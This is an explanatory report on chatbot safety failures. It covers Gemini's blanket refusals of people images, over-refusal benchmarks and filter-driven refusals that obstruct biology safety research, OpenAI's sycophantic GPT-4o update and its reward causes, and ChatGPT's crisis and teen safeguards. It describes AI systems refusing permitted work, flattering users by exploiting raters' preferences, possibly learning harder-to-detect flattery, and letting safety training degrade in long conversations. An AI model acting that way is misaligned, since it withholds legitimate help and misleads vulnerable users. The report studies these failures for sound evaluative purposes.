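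Free users could make other pictures with Imagen 3, but PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported on 11 October that generating images of people still required Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month. By then, the pause on such images had lasted more than seven months for free users. It ended later, as 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* described.

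Gemini had wrongly refused some requests for images of people, and Google's first remedy, though quick, was to refuse all of them. The lasting fix required a new model and new tests. Google published no error rates from before or after the pause, so outsiders could not measure how much either fault had shrunk.

Wrongful blocks later appeared in another part of Gemini. In May 2025, a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to disable the settings that let developers relax its safety filters, according to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*. Jack Darcy, an Australian developer building a platform for victims of sexual violence, noticed the change. Such a service must handle descriptions of abuse, which a filter for sexual or violent text is designed to detect.

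Some refusals that annoy users are deliberate. When a Google executive asked in July 2026 what Gemini still did badly, users' complaints included its limits on celebrity likenesses. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reported that Google kept those limits. Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal depends on what the system should have answered, and a company and its users may disagree about that.

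### Why a correction spreads to harmless requests

Training examples show a model what to do in particular cases but not which feature of each case matters. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with killing someone. Those requests contain the word "kill", and so does a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen computer process. If the training set contains only the harmful requests, the model can fit it by becoming more likely to refuse any request that contains the word.

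A toy calculation shows the effect. Let the chance of refusal depend on a score with three parts:

chance of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(general caution + alarming wording + harmful aim))

General caution starts at −6 and applies to every request. Alarming wording adds 3, and a harmful aim adds 2. The harmful request has both, so it scores −1, and the model refuses it 27% of the time.

Each step of training the model to refuse harmful requests raises all three parts equally, because every example contains all three. Raising each part by 2 lifts the harmful request's score to 5 and its refusal rate to 99%. But it also raises the score of the programmer's question by 4, because that question shares two of the three parts.

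If the training set also contains harmless questions with alarming wording, along with the instruction to answer them, those examples limit the increase in the first two parts. Ideally, only the part for harmful aim increases.

| Request | Refused before | After training on harmful requests only | After training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 5% | 73% | 5% |
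| Harmful | 27% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini's first fault was also a correction applied too broadly, but the result was unwanted variety in the people pictured rather than unwanted refusals. Requests for a Viking and for someone walking a dog both ask for a picture of a person, so a correction meant for one also applies to the other unless there are counterexamples or a written exception.

Real models are far more complicated, but research on their internal workings suggests the same. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews earlier findings that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, and that the model encodes its assessment of harm separately. A developer can therefore make a model refuse more without making it better at recognising harm.

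*OPIUM* (2026) measured the effect of pushing a model along such a direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the push cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%. It also cut full answers to harmless but alarming-looking prompts by about as many percentage points, from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more selective push raised full answers to 61.3%, above the original model's rate, but compliance with harmful requests rose back to 27.5%, which erased nearly three quarters of the safety gain. On a Llama model, the selective push recovered only two percentage points of full answers.

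### Measuring over-refusal

A test of over-refusal needs harmless requests that look harmful, and harmful ones to compare them with. XSTest, the first benchmark made for this purpose, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, with unsafe counterparts of similar structure. OR-Bench increased the scale to 80,000 prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs harmless and harmful prompts that share an anchor. It also has a separate set that includes about 2,500 prompts whose figurative language only sounds dangerous.

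Each model then gets two scores, the share of harmless requests it refuses and the share of harmful ones it answers. Youden's J combines these into a single measure by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to biology. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, in which the task stays the same and only the biological target changes. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to a human receptor, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. Each of 19 models answered every prompt five times in May 2026.

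Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate, 94.9%. Because the three risk levels have equal numbers of prompts, it must have refused at least 85% of the harmless ones, so its J cannot be much higher than 0.15. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests, so its additional refusals fell on harmless research.

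J gives a model a higher score for refusing the riskiest third of the prompts, which is a weakness here because those prompts also describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore ran a separate check with 15 explicitly harmful requests. Ten of the 19 models refused fewer than three quarters of those, and three of them refused only one attempt in 75.

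It is less clear whether a safer model has to refuse more harmless requests. *OR-Bench* found that safer models generally did so across the 32 models it tested. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no relationship across 21 open-weight models, with a correlation of −0.03. On OR-Bench prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

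The two findings are compatible. Making a model more reluctant raises both correct and wrongful refusals, as it did with Qwen. But models also differ in how well they recognise harm, and one that is good at this can do well on both scores. The test may also partly explain the lack of correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B on only 0.16% of toxic prompts, while *OPIUM* recorded 32.5% on a different set. If most models score near zero on harm, there is little variation for over-refusal to correlate with. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two automated judges agreed well on over-refusal but differed substantially on what counted as harmful compliance.

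The triggers for wrongful refusals can be crude. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that an answer might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. These are older, small models, but the pattern resembles Gemini's difficulty with requests that named an ethnicity.

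### Results for current models

In August 2026, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. A simple search for refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% under the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers.

The table gives the percentage of prompts refused. The first three benchmarks contain harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

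| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model alone | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 with filter blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

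Current models have nearly solved XSTest, the oldest of these benchmarks, but they still refuse between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, which are newer and harder. Progress on a familiar benchmark evidently doesn't carry over fully to new ones. These figures also show the trade-off, since the three models that wrote the most refusals on HarmBench (Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also wrote the most on FalseReject.

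Most refusals are also consistent. When Jordan put the refused harmless prompts to each model four more times, Opus 5 responded inconsistently to only about 10% of them. But these percentages come from prompts that people selected for being difficult, so they greatly overstate how often models refuse ordinary questions.

### When the filter does the refusing

Anthropic's input filter caused about half of Opus 5's refusals, blocking 794 prompts while the model itself declined 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounted for almost three quarters of the refusals. It blocked about 22% of the harmful prompts in Jordan's collection and about 9% of the harmless ones, but the collection contained far more harmless prompts, so 517 of the 794 blocked prompts were harmless. Blocks were much rarer for the other models, with 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Haiku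 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

Weidener and colleagues had seen signs of the same thing in May. Nearly all refusals from the Anthropic models cited safety policy in similar stock wording, which suggested a filter rather than case-by-case reasoning. Changing the system prompt moved the Anthropic models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models tested. The small change is also consistent with a filter outside the model, which may ignore the system prompt.

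These refusals can obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. The smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none. Both kinds of refusal are useless for screening because they leave the sequence unchecked.

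In an even odder case from November 2026, researchers gave models choices between a sure option and a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of these tasks, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), in a task about autonomy Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The order of two options doesn't affect whether a question is dangerous, so the refusals were probably a reaction to wording. The researchers could not investigate further because the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason.

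## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for most people, and the new version agreed with users too readily and praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, and it is the opposite of over-refusal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy partly as the result of a model learning to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it, which makes its answers look better without being better.

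When one user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift, ChatGPT called the idea "genius" in a reply that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. According to the title of the user's Reddit post, ChatGPT recommended putting $30,000 into it. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

ChatGPT's filters were unlikely to stop such replies, because a moderation classifier looks for prohibited content and praise is not prohibited. To tell flattery from deserved praise, a classifier has to judge the user's idea as well as the model's reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool built at Meta and designed to make this judgment. The tool sorts the user's claim into one of seven categories, such as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of faith,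 then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. It counts agreement as a failure only if the claim needed correcting. It matched the majority view of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples. To use it as a filter, OpenAI would have to assess whether its users' claims were true.

### What went into the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, its engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

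The feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI turned these clicks into an additional reward for reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the clicks are useful, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI already rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

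A small example shows how a second reward can reverse the model's preference. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can be frank or flattering. The primary reward scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the clicks, then:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user feedback

The last column of the table shows the results of the formula for perfectly optimised RLHF, assuming a penalty strength β of 0.02 and a model that at first gives both answers equally often.

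| Weight on clicks | Frank answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Frank answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 12% |

The flattering answer overtakes the frank one at a weight of 0.25. In the last row, the primary reward still makes up 70% of the total, but the model flatters the user most of the time.

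By the same arithmetic, two changes can pass their tests separately and fail together. At a weight of 0.2, the clicks cut the frank answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.04. Suppose a change to memory, tested without the clicks, cuts the lead from 0.20 to 0.15. The frank answer still leads in both tests. But if the two effects add together, the flattering answer leads by 0.01 in the combined model, which gives the frank one only 38% of the time. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores, so outsiders can't tell how close earlier versions were to the tipping point.

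ChatGPT's memory lets it use information about a person from earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect when they gave 14 models questions designed to invite agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the updated GPT-4o. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were probably responding to information about the user's views, not just to the extra text. The users were invented and the questions were deliberately difficult, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT could be quite different.

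### How much the reward explains

People's preference for flattery seems to depend on the situation. If it were consistent, any model trained on their ratings would learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two answers to their own question. The more agreeable answer won in 28% of cases and the less agreeable one in 20%, with no difference in the rest. This gap of nearly nine points came mostly from cases where agreement was appropriate, but it grew to 23 points when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong.

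In another dataset, annotators from five countries compared answers for a project on differing values. When the answers responded to wrong moral claims, the annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, so their ratings probably resemble the Arena votes more closely than this dataset.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the usual explanation that training on preferences makes models sycophantic. They tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three benchmarks of sycophancy, the models that had only learned to imitate example answers scored, on average, about as high as the finished ones. Training on preferences raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For OLMo 3, the largest increase on a test of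 agreement with users' opinions came from a later stage that rewarded checkable answers.

This is good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, though it does not rule out OpenAI's reward as a cause. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have learned sycophancy from them, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Also, none of the three developers had added live clicks from hundreds of millions of users to the reward. Most plausibly, GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic and the April update made it much worse. OpenAI's choice of replacement later supported this interpretation.

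### The decision to launch

Before a launch, OpenAI tested each candidate model on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the April model generally did well. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers in high-stakes situations, such as when users asked about health. No deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

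OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that several candidates reached this stage and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

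These results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to the training reward. A model trained on that signal would naturally do well on a test that measured it.

In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's description suggests.

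OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the impressions of a few specialists. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call". OpenAI could not practically hold back every update that somebody dislikes, but these specialists were paid to notice this kind of problem, and no other test could have found it. Unlike Bing's engineers, who had apparently never received the early complaint about Sydney, people at OpenAI had heard and discussed the concern before release.

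### From prompt edit to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. OpenAI monitored their feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to return to an earlier version.

Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared the rollback. The company did not publish its prompts, but Willison (2025) compared two leaked versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

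Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the edit as a first fix and blamed the original system message for "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI made the edit before it knew that the fault lay in the training, and later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem.

The full rollback began on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it replaced the model. The flattering version was fully deployed for about four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

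The replacement, a version from late March known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Since March, he and other leaders had been receiving odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older model would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt but kept it as the default model for months. Families later sued over harm to users in crisis during this period.

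### The rule that behaviour can block a launch

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the failure to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A compliment may please someone at first but become tiresome or misleading over a month, and a click records only the first reaction. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, revise its training and system prompts, and let users choose among several default personalities. Willison found the statement thin but welcomed OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

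In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of qualitative impressions and even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

Under this rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH. But someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to block a launch, and the people who decide also want the update to ship. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI follows the rule, because it does not have to announce launches it blocks.

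OpenAI's other promises are easier to verify. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, offer some models to volunteers before release, and explain even small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores that August with GPT-5. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects researchers had been studying separately in April.

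### Measurements of later models

With GPT-5, OpenAI addressed sycophancy through training instead of the system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that editing a system prompt changes a model's answers less than further training does. The company scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On OpenAI's own test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

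In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz welcomed the improvement but worried about the method. If training penalizes the flattery that a grader notices, the model may learn flattery that is harder to notice. OpenAI's own scores cannot show whether this has happened, because the company trained the model on a similar measure.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an outside audit, is somewhat reassuring. Another model played a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 20-turn conversations, and two research assistants graded every reply. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, as GPT-5. The score for overt praise was 1.66 per turn for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. Less praise with little more disagreement is roughly what we would expect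 if Mowshowitz's worry were justified, though OpenAI could also have simply corrected the most obvious problem first.

Such results can go out of date quickly, because OpenAI can change a model without changing its name. In the audit, Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model twice in two months through OpenAI's API (the connection that programmers use) and found that its behaviour had reversed.

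Most studies of sycophancy test chatbots through the API, although most people use the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested both in November 2026. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, a grading model checked whether each chatbot validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's version of events. For another 1,000 quarrels, Klem and Peters told the story once from each side and counted how often the chatbot cleared both people of blame. The table gives the combined percentage of sycophantic results.

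| System | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6 | 63.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4 | 47.1 |

ChatGPT had the highest rate in the app, and a developer who tested it only through the API would have seen a noticeably less sycophantic system. Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to be warm and supportive may explain the difference, but their experiment could not identify the cause. DeepSeek's lower rate in the app came from the two-sided quarrels, where it cleared both people 43% of the time, compared with 82% through the API.

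Klem and Peters chose cases where criticism was due, and their measure counts tactful criticism and sympathy as sycophancy, even though both can be appropriate. The 81.6% rate therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT flatters people in general. Klem and Peters didn't test GPT-4o in the same way, so the figure cannot show whether ChatGPT had improved or relapsed since 2025. Rankings also depend heavily on the test. In earlier work they review, Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual disagreements and the least sycophantic on the benchmark they adapted.

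Anthropic's figures for Claude are much lower, though they again use a different measure. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Other people can rarely check a claim about a user's partner or faith, and Claude has only the user's account.

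The extreme flattery of April 2025 has not returned in these measurements, but milder forms persist in models from different companies. OpenAI fixed the update within days but took more than three months to replace the underlying model.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and users quickly objected. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings of AI systems, described users who found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI evidently restored access to GPT-4o, because Kirgis and colleagues later tested it alongside GPT-5 through paid ChatGPT accounts.

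These objections are awkward for a company that wants to respect its users' preferences. Some people had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o, including its style and their familiarity with it, and warmth isn't the same as flattery. But GPT-5 was colder partly because OpenAI had trained it to validate users less. If OpenAI treated the complaints as ordinary feedback and trained on them, it would restore the kind of reward that had caused the problem in April.

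In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could soon choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in a message that the new, safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The message linked to a list of goals, one of which was to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

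## ChatGPT's safeguards for minors and people in crisis

OpenAI could reverse the worst of the GPT-4o update in a day because it still had an older model. Later, in the summer of 2025, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis could weaken as a conversation grew longer, a failure that returning to an older model would not have fixed. OpenAI has added protections every few months since then, and outside testers have kept finding gaps.

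### The Raine lawsuit and long conversations

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him guidance on ending his life. According to the lawsuit, as summarised in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, he told the chatbot that nobody else knew of his earlier attempts, and it thanked him for his trust. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*.

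OpenAI admitted to failures in two layers of its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement of 26 August 2025 that does not name the case. Since early 2023, it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and direct people to help, but in a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. The classifier used alongside the model had also failed to block some content that it should have, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was.

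Longer conversations are riskier for two reasons. First, they give the model more chances to fail. If ChatGPT gave a bad answer to one in 1,000 messages about self-harm, a conversation with 10 such messages would have a 1% chance of including a bad answer. With 500 messages, the chance would be about 39%, even if the model never got worse. Second, the model can get worse as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI described. Earlier messages influence each new reply, as they did in Bing's quarrels. Microsoft responded to those by capping the length of conversations. OpenAI chose to remind people to take breaks, which at least doesn't cut anyone off in the middle of a crisis.

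OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", so it apparently knew before the lawsuit. It had earlier acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. After the lawsuit, OpenAI quickly introduced many layers of corrections.

| Date | Correction | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls | Settings on a teenager's account |
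| October 2025 | Rerouting of sensitive chats | Which model answers |
| October 2025 | Retraining with clinicians | The model's weights |
| December 2025 | Rules for users under 18 | The written standard for the model's behaviour |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Which users get the teenage settings |
| May 2026 | Safety summaries | What the model knows about earlier chats |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Settings, prompts, classifiers and interface |
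| October 2026 | Limits on violence and weapons | Answers, conversations and accounts |

### Parental controls and rerouting

Parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's and switch off features such as memory, but the parent cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may alert the parent if its systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but it shares only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

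ChatGPT's parental controls do nothing for a teenager whose parents never set them up, or who uses ChatGPT outside the linked account. Consumer Reports quoted Stephen Balkam, founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, calling OpenAI's response to public pressure "a kind of retrofitting". That description is fair, because ChatGPT had been public for almost three years by then.

When ChatGPT detects a sensitive exchange, it reroutes it mid-conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations* lists this among the changes of October 2025. Rerouting sends the flagged request to a model that should handle it better, whereas a fallback sends it to a weaker one. But if the detector underestimates the danger, as OpenAI's classifier sometimes did, the conversation stays with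 the original model.

### Retraining with clinicians

On 3 October, less than six weeks after the August statement, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a retrained version of GPT-5. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors had helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and advising on the approach. OpenAI turned its policy into detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them to train the model and measure its progress.

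OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results. In the table, "compliant" means that an automated grader found the reply consistent with OpenAI's guides. The grader assessed replies from more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each category.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
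| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Compliant replies, August version of GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Compliant replies, October version | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% still held, about 1.5 million people a week would have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly because such conversations are rare.

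The clinicians found much less improvement than the automated grader measured. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate measured by the grader fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. We would expect the clinicians to find the larger improvement, because they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, which by OpenAI's account handled mental-health emergencies worse than the August version did.

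Part of the gap may come from the grading, because OpenAI trained the model on the same guides that the grader applied. The clinicians rated different conversations and agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. Such disagreement tends to make a real improvement look smaller. The retraining almost certainly helped, but the clinicians' 39–52% is a safer estimate of the improvement than the rise from 27% to 92%.

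OpenAI also built a test from long conversations it had selected because they were likely to go wrong, and its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on it. This result is strong if it means that 95% of whole conversations had no failure, but if it means that 95% of individual replies had no failure, a conversation with 50 equally difficult replies would probably still contain a bad one.

An outside review in November was less favourable. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that ChatGPT and its rivals had improved, most clearly in how they handled explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, where ChatGPT's failure had led to the lawsuit. It still rated them an unacceptable risk as emotional support for teenagers, because they could not safely handle the full range of conditions, from ongoing anxiety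 to acute crises.

### Carrying a warning from one chat to the next

When a user starts a new conversation, the model may not have access to an earlier mention of suicide. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that record signs of risk in earlier chats for use in later ones. The notes improved OpenAI's measure of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

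In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score suggests that some summaries contained mistakes. A mistaken note that someone has threatened violence could make ChatGPT treat that person with suspicion in later conversations.

### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI originally wanted one ideal behaviour for all users. To apply separate rules to minors, the company must know who they are, but anyone can enter a false date of birth. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would begin automatically placing users in an under-18 version. A trained model estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, hours of use, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age.

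ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, uses the same system. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users are placed in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes break reminders after 90 minutes of use within three hours, "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, and stronger measures to stop the chatbot from expressing personal feelings for its users.

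Any system that estimates age will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose a service has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 2% of the adults. It would give 10 million minors the adult version and 18 million adults the teenage one. Setting the system to classify users as minors more readily would reduce the first number and increase the second. These figures are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published error rates.

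### Referrals to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. It said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

The policy drew much more attention after a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The family of a critically wounded child sued OpenAI. ASIS International reported that the family alleges ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance", and that OpenAI had specific knowledge of long-range planning for an attack.

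OpenAI set out its procedure that April in *Our commitment to community safety*. Its human reviewers can ban a user and can also send the case for a deeper investigation. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. The user need not have named a target, a method and a time. This lets OpenAI report people who reveal a plan only in fragments, but it also gives the company more discretion over whom it reports.

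### The rules of October 2026

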